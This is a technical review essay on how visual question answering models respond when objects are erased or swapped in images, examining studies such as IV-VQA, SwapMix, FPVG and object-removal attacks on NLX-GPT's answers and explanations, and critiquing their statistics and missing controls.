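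The sports ball is a harder case. The question asks which sport the picture shows, the program erases the ball, and models switch their answer to "tennis". According to *Making the V in VQA Matter*, baseball and tennis are the most common answers in VQA v2 to questions that begin "what sport", so the new answer looks like a guess from the wording of the question. The program could remove the ball because the question doesn't mention it, but a ball is good evidence of the sport. If the correct answer is still clear from the players' clothes or the pitch, the model has made a mistake, but the mistake is failing to use the remaining evidence rather than relying on a spurious cue.

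Agarwal and colleagues selected all of these examples. They show that such flips occur, but not how many of the 108,239 items resemble the toilet example and how many resemble the cone example.

### Could bad edits explain the flips?

Flips became only slightly more common as the erased object grew, which suggests that they weren't simply caused by large erasures damaging the image. CNN+LSTM's answers changed from right to wrong on about 7% of items when the object covered less than 1% of the image, and on 8.7% when it covered 9–10%. Larger objects were not tested, so this holds only for fairly small removals.

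This result has two possible explanations. The effect may depend on which object was removed rather than how many pixels changed, which would support the paper's argument. Or these models may be so unstable that a small change anywhere in the image alters some of their answers, and a larger change alters few more.

The edits might also have made the stored answer wrong. In the human check mentioned earlier, all three annotators upheld the answer for 91% of edited images. This result is stronger than it first appears, because Agarwal and colleagues sampled only items on which at least one model had flipped, taking up to 100 from each of 65 question types. Individually, the annotators accepted 95–98% of the answers, and all three rejected the same answer in only 0.04% of cases (about two images). Even if every item without unanimous approval were a faulty edit, nine in ten of the sampled flips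 would remain.

That sample came from a pool of 27,621 items, or 25.5% of the test set. The pool would have been 17.9% of the test set if SAAA and SNMN had flipped only where CNN+LSTM did, and about 29% if the three models had flipped independently, so the actual figure is closer to independence. All three learned from the same training data, so a spurious cue in that data should often make them flip on the same pictures, as the toilet did, but they mostly flipped on different ones. Differences in design could explain part of this, but it would also be expected if many flips were accidents of a particular model.

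### The argument from chance

Sometimes a model answers incorrectly on the original image but correctly after an object is erased. Agarwal and colleagues take this as evidence that the object had been misleading the model. To rule out luck, they estimate the chance of a wrong answer turning right at 0.013%, assuming 3,000 equally likely answers. The rate for CNN+LSTM is 6.8%, about 500 times higher.

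The figure of 0.013% is what one gets by dividing CNN+LSTM's error rate by the number of answers:

0.398 × 1/3,000 ≈ 0.00013

It helps to separate the quantities involved. Let w be the share of items that the model first gets wrong, r the share of those wrong answers that change for some reason unconnected with what the erased object is, and c the chance that a changed answer is the right one. Luck then produces wrong → right flips at the rate

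w × r × c

The paper's figure amounts to setting r = 1 and c = 1/3,000. The value of r is generous, since it treats every wrong answer as redrawn at random after the edit. The value of c is too low by a factor of nearly 3,000 for yes/no questions. A trained model answers "Is this a museum?" with "yes" or "no" rather than drawing from 3,000 answers. If it wrongly answers "yes" and then changes its answer, the new answer will almost always be "no", which is right, so c is close to 1.

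Suppose a model gets 20% of yes/no questions wrong, and an edit that removes nothing important changes one in ten of those wrong answers. Then w × r × c = 0.2 × 0.1 × 1, or 2%. That is about 150 times the paper's chance figure, even though no object misled the model.

The chance argument is weakest for yes/no questions, which make up more than half of the test by the estimate from Gurari and Grauman's numbers. Their share is this high because of the unanimity filter, which was meant to keep out ambiguous questions.

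A rough calculation from the table suggests that luck could explain all the changes from wrong to right. When a model abandoned a wrong answer, the new answer was right 69% of the time for CNN+LSTM (6.8 out of 9.8), 66% for SAAA and 72% for SNMN. If 57% of these changes were on yes/no questions, and all of those led to the right answer, only 20–33% of the other changes would have to be right to reach these totals. A model that switched at random among three to five plausible answers would achieve that rate, and many questions about colours or small numbers have about that many.

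The 57% is the weak point of this calculation because it comes from an earlier dataset. Models also tend to do better on yes/no questions, so those questions would make up a smaller share of the wrong answers. If the true share were 40%, the success rate on the remaining questions would have to be about one half, which is harder to attribute to luck. The supplement gives flips by type of question but not their direction within each type, so the published figures do not settle whether luck explains the result.

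The results still support a more limited conclusion than the original inference. The correct answer was the same before and after the edit, so any change in a model's answer, even from wrong to right, shows that the answer depended on something it should not have depended on. Random switching also explains some individual cases badly. The correct answer to "What is the purple thing?" is "pillow", but SAAA and SNMN both said "remote". When the program erased a remote control from the picture, both said "blanket". Switching at random among plausible answers would not explain why both models abandoned "remote" when the remote disappeared. Comparing how often the abandoned answer names the erased object with how often it names another object in the picture would have tested the paper's explanation far better than the 3,000-answer calculation.

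### No edit that removed nothing

How to interpret these flip rates depends on r, the rate at which answers change when an edit removes nothing of substance. Agarwal and colleagues did not measure r. They had no control edit, such as inpainting a patch of bare wall of the same size and shape as the erased object, so their flip rates combine the effect of losing the object with the effect of editing the image at all. Such a control is feasible. *Where Vision Becomes Text* (2026), a study of how models read text in images, reports that inpainting random regions of matched size lowered performance by only 0.1 points.

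There is good reason to think that r is not zero. In Li and colleagues' results, the smaller UNITER answered about 83% of the IV-VQA items correctly. By a rough calculation from their figures, about 5% of its right answers changed after a removal, compared with 27% of its wrong answers. Models often have low confidence in their wrong answers, so a small change to the image may be enough to alter them.

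Later work on VLMs measured how often answers changed when no object was removed. *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya, 2025) shifted images sideways by up to 16 pixels, wrapping the strip pushed off one edge around to the other. Each shift changed 4–8% of the answers of five open models, 8% of GPT-4o's and 7% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's. SAAA and SNMN changed their answers about as often when a whole class of object was removed. The shifted-image questions came from a benchmark designed to be difficult, though, and IV-VQA's unanimous questions are easier.

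The effect is smaller on more ordinary questions. In *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026), mild corruptions such as blur and noise turned about 1.8% of answers from right to wrong and about 1% from wrong to right. So even with every object still in place, wrong answers become right at a rate far above 0.013%.

More capable models also have this problem. Jung, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Looks the Same, Answers Differently*, made up to 15 slightly lighter or darker copies of each picture in a set of science problems. At least one copy changed GPT-5.5's answer on 9.6% of the questions and Claude Opus 4.8's on 21.7%. These rates count a change on any of up to 15 copies, so they are not comparable to IV-VQA's rate for a single edit. The average rate per copy could be as low as 0.6% for GPT-5.5 and 1.4% for Claude Opus 4.8.

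Subtracting any of these numbers from the 7.9% or the 6.5% would be wrong, because they come from different models, questions and disturbances. They still imply that the flip rates in *Towards Causal VQA* measure instability under object removal, and that the share of that instability due to spurious cues is unknown.

### Taking away one of the things to be counted

Agarwal and colleagues' second dataset, CV-VQA ("covariant VQA"), avoids part of this difficulty. It has about 4,000 test items, all counting questions, and each edit erases one of the objects to be counted. If a model gives the same number before and after the edit, an unintended change to the image can't explain the failure, because the answer did not change.

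The three models failed to lower their answer by exactly one on 78–81% of the items. In one example, the program erases the only plane in the air, and all three models still count one. In another, it erases one of five children, and all three models answer "2" before and after the edit.

The headline figure measures consistency rather than accuracy. Items on which the model miscounted the original picture but counted the edited one correctly account for 20 to 25 percentage points of it. SAAA, meanwhile, passed the test on a picture of two zebras by answering "3" before the edit and "2" after it. Guessing also contributes to the failures. Agrawal and colleagues found that "2" was the answer to 26% of the questions that called for a number in the first VQA dataset. A model that always answered "2" would score reasonably on such questions but fail every item in CV-VQA.

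SAAA's results support a stricter estimate that needs no assumption about lucky answers. SAAA went from right to wrong on 31.7% of items and passed the test on 21.6%. It was right both times on at most the 21.6% it passed, so it was right about the original on at most 53.3%. Removing a single object therefore caused a severe failure, with SAAA miscounting at least 59% of the pictures it had originally counted correctly.

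Li and colleagues report that UNITER and its variants cut the failures on this test to 36–41%, although their accuracy on ordinary counting questions was only four to eight points above SAAA's. Li and colleagues attribute the improvement to the variety of pictures in pre-training. The form of the input may also have helped. UNITER receives a photograph as a list of regions that an object detector has picked out, so erasing a zebra will often remove an entry from the list.

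## Replacing irrelevant objects inside the model's input features

Like UNITER, many VQA systems from about 2018 to 2022 took as input a list of vectors, one for each object a detector had found. Researchers can delete or swap objects in such a list without editing the image, so they do not need inpainting and can try hundreds of edits on one question. One such test changed 45% of a model's correct answers, far more than erasing objects from photographs did, but the two rates measure different things.

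### A picture as a list of vectors

*Bottom-Up and Top-Down Attention for Image Captioning and Visual Question Answering* popularised this format. A detector called Faster R-CNN draws k boxes on the photograph and produces a vector for each, and the VQA model receives only the set

V = {v₁, ..., v_k}

In *Pythia v0.1* (2018), which won that year's VQA Challenge, each vector had 2,048 numbers. Deleting the dog from the park photograph means removing its vector, and changing the dog to a cat means replacing its vector with a cat's vector from another photograph. All the other vectors stay the same.

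This method still needs a rule for deciding which objects are relevant. Agarwal and colleagues matched words in the question to object classes, but the GQA dataset allows a more precise rule. A program generated GQA's questions from detailed annotations of each photograph, and the dataset stores the reasoning steps for each question and the objects selected at each step. For "What color is the statue in front of the trees?", the steps are to find the trees, then the statue in front of them, then its colour. Objects selected at any step are relevant, and all others are context. Because this rule picks out individual objects, a second statue elsewhere in the photograph counts as context, whereas word matching would treat every statue as relevant.

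### SwapMix

*SwapMix* (Gupta, Li and colleagues, 2022) replaces one context object at a time, in two ways. A class swap replaces the object with one of a similar class, such as a car with a truck, taxi or bus. Similar classes are found by comparing the word vectors of their names. An attribute swap keeps the class but changes a property, such as replacing a red bus with a yellow one. Each context object gets k swaps of each kind, so a picture with m context objects has m × 2k trials. The default k is 10, which gives 20 trials per object.

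In one example, replacing a tennis ball with a soccer ball changed the model's answer about the colour of a woman's dress from orange to white. In another, turning a blue signboard green changed the answer about the colour of someone's shorts from grey to green, which suggests that the model took the colour from the signboard.

Gupta and colleagues tested MCAN, an attention-based model, and LXMERT, a transformer pretrained on five collections of images and text. They also trained versions of both that took hand-annotated names, attributes and positions from GQA as input instead of the detector's vectors. Their main measure, "context reliance", is the share of originally correct answers that change in at least one trial.

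| | MCAN, detector's vectors | MCAN, true labels | LXMERT, detector's vectors | LXMERT, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70.6% | 90.3% | 83.8% | 91.6% |
| Correct answers changed by any swap | 45.1% | 16.4% | 10.1% | 18.9% |
| by any class swap | 39.4% | 15.5% | 8.2% | 18.8% |
| by any attribute swap | 34.5% | 3.7% | 8.8% | 1.4% |
| Questions answered correctly in every trial | 38.8% | 75.5% | 75.3% | 74.3% |

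A third model, OSCAR, had a context reliance of 26.3%. When a class had too few similar classes, the program added random ones, which could put an implausible object in the scene. Without the random classes, MCAN's rate was 40.3%. The difference is almost five points, although Gupta and colleagues call it negligible.

### Worst-case rates and single-edit rates

The 45% is a worst-case rate, because one successful swap among all the trials is enough for a question to count. If each of n independent swaps changes an answer with probability p, the chance that at least one does so is

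1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each of 20 swaps independently has a 2% chance of changing the model's answer, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. A model that keeps its answer in 98% of single edits would therefore fail about a third of the questions.

SwapMix often uses far more than 20 trials. A later study of GQA counted an average of 62 irrelevant boxes per picture, which would mean 1,240 trials. If those trials were independent, a flip probability of 0.05% per swap would produce MCAN's 45%.

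The swaps are not independent. Halving k to 5 lowered MCAN's rate only to 38.1%, and doubling the number of independent trials from there would have raised it to 62% rather than about 45%. The flips must be concentrated on certain fragile questions, so the average rate per swap is probably well above 0.05%. With 1,240 trials per question, the worst-case rate alone is consistent with an average anywhere from 0.04%, if one swap succeeds on each affected question, to 45%, if they all do.

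MCAN's worst-case rate therefore can't be compared directly with the 7.9% of answers that SAAA changed when Agarwal and colleagues erased objects from photographs, because the SAAA figure counts every edited picture separately. The sixfold difference does not mean that MCAN relies on context six times as much. A worst-case rate is useful for judging whether an attacker could find a damaging edit, while a single-edit rate describes the effect of a typical edit. Reporting MCAN's average over all trials alongside its worst case would have allowed a comparison.

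### How much of the reliance comes from poor perception

Gupta and colleagues conclude from MCAN's fall from 45.1% to 16.4% that context reliance comes largely from imperfect perception. This is plausible because if the detector misses the statue or labels it a person, the model can't learn to read the statue's colour from its vector and learns to rely on whatever usually accompanies the right answer instead. Reich and Schultz (2024) found in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* that the detector's output contained every relevant object with the right name and attributes for only 30% of their GQA training questions.

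But the true labels also changed the test. An attribute swap replaces the whole vector with one from another photograph if the model uses the detector's vectors, but changes only the code for the attribute if the model uses true labels. The edit is much smaller with true labels, which may be why the rate for attribute swaps fell by nearly 90% while the rate for class swaps fell by about 60%. With the detector's vectors, turning a red bus into a yellow one changed almost as many answers as turning it into a car, so part of the effect may come from any change to the vector, regardless of what the change represents.

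The number of trials may differ too, since people usually annotate fewer objects than a detector finds. If swaps on different objects acted independently, having 3.3 times as many objects to swap would be enough to raise 16.4% to 45%. The paper doesn't report how many context objects each condition had, so the size of the perception effect is uncertain.

LXMERT's context reliance, by contrast, rose from 10.1% to 18.9% with true labels. Gupta and colleagues warn that the lower figure is unreliable because LXMERT's pretraining included the test images. Its usual input also has only 36 boxes, which limits the number of trials. LXMERT's apparent advantage disappears with true labels, where the two models are close (16.4% and 18.9%).

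### Deleting the whole background

Earlier, in *Object-Centric Diagnosis of Visual Reasoning*, Yang, Mao and colleagues (2020) used GQA's reasoning steps to make a single, much larger edit. They deleted every detected object that did not overlap any object selected in the steps, then asked the question again. They left LXMERT out of this test because of its pretraining.

| Model | Accuracy before → after | Right answers that became wrong | Wrong answers that became right |
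|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom-Up (attention) | 53.7% → 56.3% | 5.9% | 12.7% |
| LCGN (graph network) | 63.9% → 65.8% | 4.8% | 10.1% |
| MMN (modular) | 68.9% → 70.1% | 6.3% | 17.3% |
| NS-VQA (symbolic program) | 40.5% → 38.6% | 5.8% | 1.2% |

The last two columns are shares of the originally right and originally wrong answers, respectively. Removing the whole background made each model get about one in twenty of its originally right answers wrong, but three of the four became more accurate overall. Yang and colleagues suggest that the deletion helped these models focus on the relevant objects. Some of the gain may be luck, as with pixel edits, especially on yes/no questions. NS-VQA matches names in a list by fixed rules, so deleting background entries seldom changes which remaining entries it selects.

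Yang and colleagues also report that a symbolic model lost 1.2% of its right answers, down from 5.8%, when it was given the true list of objects and relations. This would support the perception argument, but the figures conflict. Accuracy fell from 95.3% to 94.4%, and 88% of the wrong answers reportedly became right. For both to be true, the model must have lost about 5.3% of its right answers rather than 1.2%.

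When Yang and colleagues deleted the relevant objects instead, the models lost 34–59% of their correct answers, so they still answered many of those questions correctly without the evidence. Even when random numbers replaced every object's vector, LCGN answered 37.7% of questions correctly.

### Testing relevant and irrelevant objects separately

Reich, Putze and Schultz (2023), in *Measuring Faithful and Plausible Visual Grounding in VQA*, designed a measure called FPVG to catch models that pass a background test by making little use of the picture. It runs each question three times: with all objects, with only the relevant ones, and with only the irrelevant ones. The question counts as well grounded if

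a_all = a_rel and a_all ≠ a_irrel

where a is the model's answer in each run. The answer has to survive the loss of the context and change when the evidence is gone. It doesn't have to be correct.

The average picture had 91 detected boxes, of which 5 were relevant and 62 irrelevant. The other 24 overlapped a relevant object too much to count as irrelevant but too little to count as relevant, so both reduced versions leave them out.

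The share of well-grounded questions ranged from 22.6% for MAC to 36.2% for VLR, a symbolic system designed for grounding. MCAN scored 26.4%. It answered 65.8% of the questions correctly, but more than two thirds of those answers failed the grounding test.

These low scores do not mainly reflect reliance on irrelevant objects. On a smaller version of GQA, UpDn, the attention model from *Bottom-Up and Top-Down Attention*, kept its answer on 77.6% of questions when it received only the relevant objects, but only 17.5% of questions passed both conditions. On about 60% of questions, then, UpDn gave the same answer with all objects, with only the relevant ones and with only the irrelevant ones. MCAN's accuracy rose from 65.8% to 67.3% when it received only the relevant objects. In SwapMix, 45% of its correct answers became wrong under at least one swap, but the model evidently didn't need the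 context for most of them.

The pass mark is also strict for yes/no questions. A model that uses the evidence properly when it has it and guesses at random when it doesn't will fail half of them, because its guess will match the original answer. Incomplete annotations cause further failures. Reich and colleagues give the example of a question about the colour of a soccer player's jersey, for which GQA marks one player as relevant. The "irrelevant" set may still contain teammates in the same jersey, so a model can reasonably keep its answer.

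FPVG is more useful for comparing models under the same conditions, and two later comparisons are relevant to the SwapMix results. In *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, Reich and Schultz corrected the relevant objects in the training data only, then tested every model on ordinary detector output, using questions for which that output was complete. The well-grounded share rose from 26.8% to 32.2% for UpDn and from 26.8% to 32.8% for LXMERT. Because the test inputs were the same, this is clearer evidence than the SwapMix contrast that poor perception during training weakens grounding, though the effect is modest. In *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA* (2024), they pretrained LXMERT afresh for each split of the data. It was more accurate than UpDn on questions that resembled the training data (70.1% against 64.5%), but its well-grounded share was no higher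 (24.1% against 24.3%). This strengthens the suspicion that LXMERT's stability in SwapMix came partly from training on the test images.

### What feature edits gain and lose

Editing the vectors avoids the seams, blurred patches and invented objects that inpainting can add. The detector also needs to run only once per photograph, however many edits follow. But a vector describes more than the contents of its box, so the edit isolates the object less precisely than it appears to.

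Faster R-CNN converts the whole photograph into features and then crops each box from them, so the box's features already include information from its surroundings. *Evaluating Context for Deep Object Detectors* (Kayhan and van Gemert, 2022) demonstrated this with small networks that had to tell pullovers from shirts. Each picture showed the garment in one corner and other items of clothing in the remaining three. When each garment always appeared with the same other items, a network that cropped after processing, as Faster R-CNN does, was 99.7% accurate. Its accuracy fell to 1.8% when the test pictures swapped the items shown with pullovers and those shown with shirts. A network that cropped the garment before processing was 87.9% accurate in both tests.

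The bench's vector may therefore still carry traces of the dog after the dog's vector is removed, and a model that keeps reporting a dog could be using those traces. Similarly, the irrelevant boxes in FPVG may contain hints of the relevant object. A swap also brings in traces of another scene. Detectors often draw several boxes around one object, so swapping one vector can leave the model's input with both a tennis ball and a soccer ball in the same place.

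The edited list may not match any real picture. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, argue that a model's response to an input with parts removed depends partly on its prior and its random initial weights. A model trained on lists of about 90 boxes may respond oddly to a list of five, whichever five remain. If a model expects a fixed number of vectors, the researcher also has to choose what replaces the removed ones. Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VisFIS*, tried five replacements while developing a training method that hides objects. Four, including zeros and random noise, led to accuracies of 68.6–70.7%, but shuffling the numbers among the hidden vectors led to 46.1%.

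Agarwal and colleagues' annotators looked at edited photographs to judge whether the correct answer still held, but nobody can judge this by looking at an edited list of vectors. The method also requires a separate vector for each object. The encoders of current VLMs mix information between patches, so usually no set of vectors represents only a single object.

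## Removing objects and the explanations a model gives

The experiments so far compared only models' answers. Some VQA systems also write a reason for each answer, and the reason can be wrong even when the answer is right. Suppose a photograph shows a man in a coat on a snowy path, and a model answers "yes" to "Is it cold?", giving the man's coat as its reason. If an editor erases the man, "yes" is still correct because of the snow, but the model needs a new reason, so the edit is invariant for the answer and covariant for the explanation.

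Yeh and colleagues erased objects that people had cited in their explanations. The model's accuracy and explanation scores were lower after this edit than under two pixel-level attacks. Much of the difference in explanation scores could come from the scoring, which compares the model's new explanation with one that names the erased object. The published examples are better evidence, because the model's reasons in them contradict its answer.

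### A model that writes its answer and reason together

The attack targeted DistilGPT2, a small language model that receives the image through CLIP's encoder. *NLX-GPT* (Sammani, Mukherjee and Deligiannis, 2022) introduced this design. They kept the encoder fixed and trained the language model on image captions, then on questions with human-written answers and explanations. The model outputs a single string containing the answer, the word "because" and the explanation, in that order. Older systems such as PJ-X, which *The Illusion of Competence* (2024) describes alongside NLX-GPT, produce the answer and the explanation in two separate steps.

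Sammani and colleagues argue that writing both together connects the explanation to the reasoning behind the answer. But the model writes from left to right, so the probability of an answer a and explanation e splits into two parts:

p(a, e | I, q) = p(a | I, q) × p(e | I, q, a)

When a model chooses its answer before writing an explanation, the answer doesn't depend on the explanation. The model can pick its answer from one cue in the image and then write an explanation that suits the answer but mentions a different cue. Lai, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Faithful Natural Language Explanation Using Multi-Level Contrastive Learning in VQA*, reversed the order, so that their model writes the explanation first and the answer can depend on it. This raised accuracy slightly, from 86.5% to 87.7% on one dataset, but it doesn't guarantee that the answer depends on the stated reason.

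### Changing the reason without removing anything

*Black-Box Attacks on Image Activity Prediction and Its Natural Language Explanations* (Baia, Poggioni and Cavallaro, 2023), which predates the work of Yeh and colleagues, tested how closely NLX-GPT's two outputs are connected. It used a version of the model trained to name the activity in a photograph and explain its choice. The attacks left every object in place and changed only the look of the picture. One method tried up to 1,000 random recolourings per image, without recolouring people, and another searched through combinations of photo filters.

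The attacks had two separate goals. The first was to change the predicted activity while keeping the explanation similar, and the best method did this for 64.6% of 1,829 images that the model had originally got right. The second was to change the explanation while keeping the predicted activity the same, and the best method succeeded on 77.5%. Explanations counted as similar if a sentence-embedding model scored their similarity at 0.85 or above on a scale from 0 to 1. Two wordings of "he is standing on a bridge with a backpack" scored 0.97.

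These are worst-case rates, since the search had to find only one successful version of each picture. A changed explanation may also still be true, because a photograph can contain several good reasons for the same answer. Results for the first goal are more revealing, because the model gave much the same reason for two different activities. This was not only a result of the search, since about a third of the changed predictions still came with a similar explanation when the filter attack was used only to change the activity.

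### Erasing an object that a person cited

Yeh and colleagues used two datasets with photographs from COCO. VQA-X adds human explanations to questions from the dataset of Agrawal and colleagues and has about 33,000 question–answer pairs. A-OKVQA has about 25,000 questions, which generally require common sense as well as the picture. For each question, a program finds the objects it may erase:

S_candidate = S_E ∩ (S_I \ S_QA)

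The program takes the object categories in the image (S_I), drops those mentioned in the question or answer (S_QA), and keeps only those also mentioned in the reference explanation (S_E).

*S3C* (Suo, Sun and colleagues, 2023) includes an example from VQA-X that shows the effect. The question is "Is this a bar?", the answer is "yes", and the reference explanation mentions drinks on a long countertop with people eating and drinking. Neither the question nor the answer names an object, so the people are candidates for removal.

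Agarwal and colleagues could erase any object in S_I \ S_QA within their limits. Yeh and colleagues erase only objects in that set that a person gave as a reason, which are the most likely to be real evidence. Although the bar may still be recognisable without its customers, a party may not be recognisable without its guests. Yeh and colleagues report no human check of the stored answers like the one in *Towards Causal VQA*, so some of the lost accuracy may come from sensible answers that don't match the old answer key.

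### Results against two pixel-level attacks

The two comparison attacks, dispersion reduction (DR) and self-supervised perturbation (SSP), make small changes to pixel values across the whole image. DR evens out the values in an image encoder's internal features, while SSP pushes those features as far as it can from their original values. Neither uses the model's answers, so both work on a model that writes free text.

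Yeh and colleagues scored explanations for correctness, detail and context using a method that Maaz and colleagues designed for Video-ChatGPT, a model that answers questions about videos. In that method, a language model rates each output against a reference, with a top score of 5. Yeh and colleagues do not state what scale they used. In the table, the first score covers all explanations and the second covers only those that came with a correct answer.

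| | Accuracy | Correctness | Detail | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-X, DR | 74.1% | 2.79 / 3.03 | 1.90 / 1.97 | 3.11 / 3.26 |
| VQA-X, SSP | 72.6% | 2.72 / 2.98 | 1.88 / 1.97 | 3.01 / 3.19 |
| VQA-X, object removal | 70.1% | 2.20 / 2.39 | 1.73 / 1.77 | 2.47 / 2.57 |
| A-OKVQA, DR | 36.8% | 2.22 / 3.09 | 1.78 / 2.17 | 2.69 / 3.44 |
| A-OKVQA, SSP | 38.7% | 2.26 / 3.00 | 1.75 / 2.05 | 2.77 / 3.36 |
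| A-OKVQA, object removal | 33.3% | 1.93 / 2.72 | 1.56 / 1.89 | 2.35 / 3.04 |

Object removal gave the lowest figure in every column. The paper compares the attack with "original conditions" but reports no results for unedited pictures, so readers can't tell how much the attack reduced accuracy.

Earlier papers don't provide a reliable baseline for accuracy without the attacks. On A-OKVQA, Suo and colleagues report 32.7% for NLX-GPT on the validation questions and 28.7% on the test questions, and all three attacked results in the table are higher. Even the improved model of Lai and colleagues reached only 34.7%, below the results under DR and SSP. The attacks are unlikely to have made the model more accurate, so the model, the questions or the scoring must differ from those in the earlier papers. The 83.1% that Sammani and colleagues report for NLX-GPT on VQA-X, which would suggest a fall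 of 13 points, is therefore an unreliable baseline too.

Accuracy under object removal was lower than under DR and SSP, by 2.5 to 4.0 points on VQA-X and 3.5 to 5.4 points on A-OKVQA. VQA-X has 1,400 validation questions. If Yeh and colleagues used all of them, each accuracy figure has a margin of error of about 2.4 points, and the gap between removal and SSP could be due to chance. The margin would be wider if many questions had no eligible object. The paper doesn't report how many questions had one, or whether DR and SSP were tested on the same questions.

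DR and SSP may also have had little effect on the explanations. ROUGE-L scores an explanation by the longest sequence of words it shares with the reference in the same order, even if other words come between them. On VQA-X, the score was 47.0 under DR, 47.1 under SSP and 43.0 under object removal, while Sammani and colleagues report 48.7 for unedited pictures. The comparison is rough because METEOR, another word-matching score, is about twice as high in the newer paper, which suggests that the two papers used different scoring software. Still, it may not have been hard for object removal to do more damage than DR and SSP.

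### Scoring against a reference that names the missing object

When Yeh and colleagues counted only explanations that accompanied correct answers, the correctness score on VQA-X was still 0.64 lower under object removal than under DR, so wrong answers can't account for the gap. The model's explanations may have become worse, but a perfect model would also lose points under object removal.

Suppose the reference explanation for the snowy photograph is "the man is wearing a coat". After the man is removed, a faithful model might write "there is snow on the ground". Both sentences have six words, and their longest common subsequence is one word, so ROUGE-L is 1/6, or 17%. A model that still repeats the reference explanation after the edit gets a higher score, 100%, although the picture no longer contains a man.

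Using a language model as the judge would allow for different wording, but the same problem would remain if the judge only compared the explanation with the old reference. The problem affects every item in the test because the rule selects only objects that the reference names.

Yeh and colleagues set two standards that conflict here. They assume in the method description that a robust model's explanations will reflect the modified image, but in the results they expect explanations to "remain consistent despite minor visual differences". The scores fit the second standard, but the first is the right one when the edit has removed the reason the model gave.

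One solution is to ask people about the edited pictures. Wen, Madinei and Eckstein (2026), in *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description*, did this for descriptions of scenes. They took 307 photographs and erased three to six objects from each, one at a time, which gave 1,306 edited pictures. About ten people described each version, and nobody saw two versions of the same scene. The importance of an object o is the change in the descriptions when it disappears:

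importance(o) = 1 − average similarity between descriptions with o and descriptions without o

Similarity here means the cosine similarity of sentence embeddings. The formula is the same for people and models, so a large change in a model's description counts as a fault only if people's descriptions changed less. The 19 models tested agreed with people on the most important object in 57–65% of scenes. Two groups of people agreed with each other in 73% of scenes, and guessing would agree with people in about 25%. Compared with people, the models gave more weight to large and central objects and less to the presence of a person.

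Wen and colleagues studied descriptions, but their design would also suit explanations of answers. People could answer each question about the edited picture and give their reasons, and their responses would replace the outdated answer and reference explanation.

### The pond and the old photograph

Yeh and colleagues show two examples of the attack. In the first, the question is "Is this the ocean?" and the correct answer is "no". They say the model first answered correctly because there was a dog in the water, and switched to "yes" when the attack removed the dog.

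The figure only partly supports this account. The explanation about a running dog belongs to the picture altered by SSP, and the figure shows no output for the untouched photograph. The picture altered by DR also contains the dog, but there the model answered "no" and gave "a lake and land" as the reason, so it could evidently reach the right answer without citing the dog. The printed reference explanation doesn't mention the dog either, only that this is a small pond and the other shore is close by. The selection rule requires the reference to name the erased object, so the program may have used a different explanation. VQA-X stores several for some questions.

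The change to "yes" is still a mistake, because the water is a pond with or without the dog. The model's new explanation, that there are large green trees and a lake, supports answering "no".

The question in the second example is "Is this an old photo?" The correct answer is "no", and the reference explanation is that the photo has crisp, vibrant colours and shows a man in modern clothes. Under both DR and SSP, the model answered "no" and gave the man's modern clothing as the reason. After the people were erased, it still answered "no", but its explanation was "it is in black and white".

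This matches the figure. The model could no longer use the clothes as evidence. It could have cited the colours, but it said the picture was in black and white. A snowy slope without brightly dressed skiers may contain little colour, which could make the error less extreme than it sounds. But even if the picture were in black and white, that would be a reason to think the photograph was old. An accuracy test would miss the problem because the model's answer was right.

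One possible cause is that "it is in black and white" was a common explanation for old photographs in the training data, and the model defaulted to it when the clothes were removed. Counting how often this phrase follows such questions in VQA-X would be a simple check.

Two checks can detect contradictions like these without a reference explanation. Sammani and colleagues give a second language model the question and the explanation, without the answer, and ask it to predict the answer. Given "it is in black and white", it should predict that the photograph is old, which would expose the conflict. *Believing without Seeing* (2025) describes a related score called contrastiveness. After any mention of the possible answers is hidden in the explanation, a language model estimates how strongly the remaining text supports each answer. An explanation scores well if it supports the original model's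 answer and rules out the alternatives. Neither check uses the picture, so neither would detect an explanation that fits the answer but describes something that isn't there.

### No comparison with other edits

The two examples show that the model can produce contradictory explanations after a removal, but they don't show that removal makes such explanations more common. The same kind of model often produces them for unedited pictures. In a study by Suo and colleagues, three people judged NLX-GPT's explanations on VQA-X and marked 20.3% as irrelevant, meaning they did not match the image, and 22.2% as insufficient to justify the answer. In an example from Lai and colleagues, a model produced the explanation that it is summer because people are skiing and snowboarding.

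Measuring the effect of removal would require the same judgements before and after the edit. It would also require a second removal from the same photograph, of an object that nobody had mentioned:

S_control = S_I \ (S_QA ∪ S_E)

The ∪ sign combines the two sets, so S_control contains the objects that do not appear in the question, the answer or the reference explanation. If erasing one of these caused as many contradictions as erasing a cited object, the contradictions would come from a general sensitivity to edited pictures, not from the loss of the evidence. This is a real possibility, since even much larger models changed some answers when Rosenfeld and colleagues only shifted the picture.

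The control object would need to be about the same size as the cited one, because many of the edits were probably substantial, judging by their CLIP similarity. Yeh and colleagues also used COCO's bounding boxes to locate objects, so the inpainting model may have replaced some of the background around each object. DR and SSP can't replace a control removal, because they leave every object in place and change the pixels in a different way.

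Yeh and colleagues conclude that the model relies on superficial correlations instead of understanding the scene. Their results fit this conclusion, but they would also fit a model that uses the cited object as proper evidence and handles its absence badly. In the old-photo example, modern clothing is a good reason to think a photograph is recent, and the model's error was in what it wrote after that evidence was removed.

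### Rewording the question and adding background knowledge

The paper also attacks the model by rewording questions with BERT-Attack, a program that replaces words with near-synonyms. In one example, "Is this at an event?" becomes "Is this at an invitational?", and the model answers "no" and explains that there are no people in the picture, although the photograph shows people in costume.

The proposed remedy targets this second attack. GPT-4o writes brief background knowledge about the question, such as a definition of "event", and the program adds it to the model's input. Yeh and colleagues then fine-tune the model on these longer inputs. The extra text helped the model with the reworded questions, but it can be useless. For a question about whether a dress had sleeves, GPT-4o supplied a fact about the dress whose colours people argued over online in 2015.

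Yeh and colleagues do not report testing the remedy on edited pictures, and there is little reason to expect it to work on them. GPT-4o receives only the question, so it would write the same text whether or not the dog was still in the pond.

### Larger models

DistilGPT2 is far smaller than current VLMs. Yeh and colleagues left tests on larger models such as LLaVA and Qwen-VL to future work, and no one seems to have published a repeat of their attack on such models. Ding and colleagues test VLMs with edited pictures, but they choose the edit based on the model's own explanation rather than a person's.

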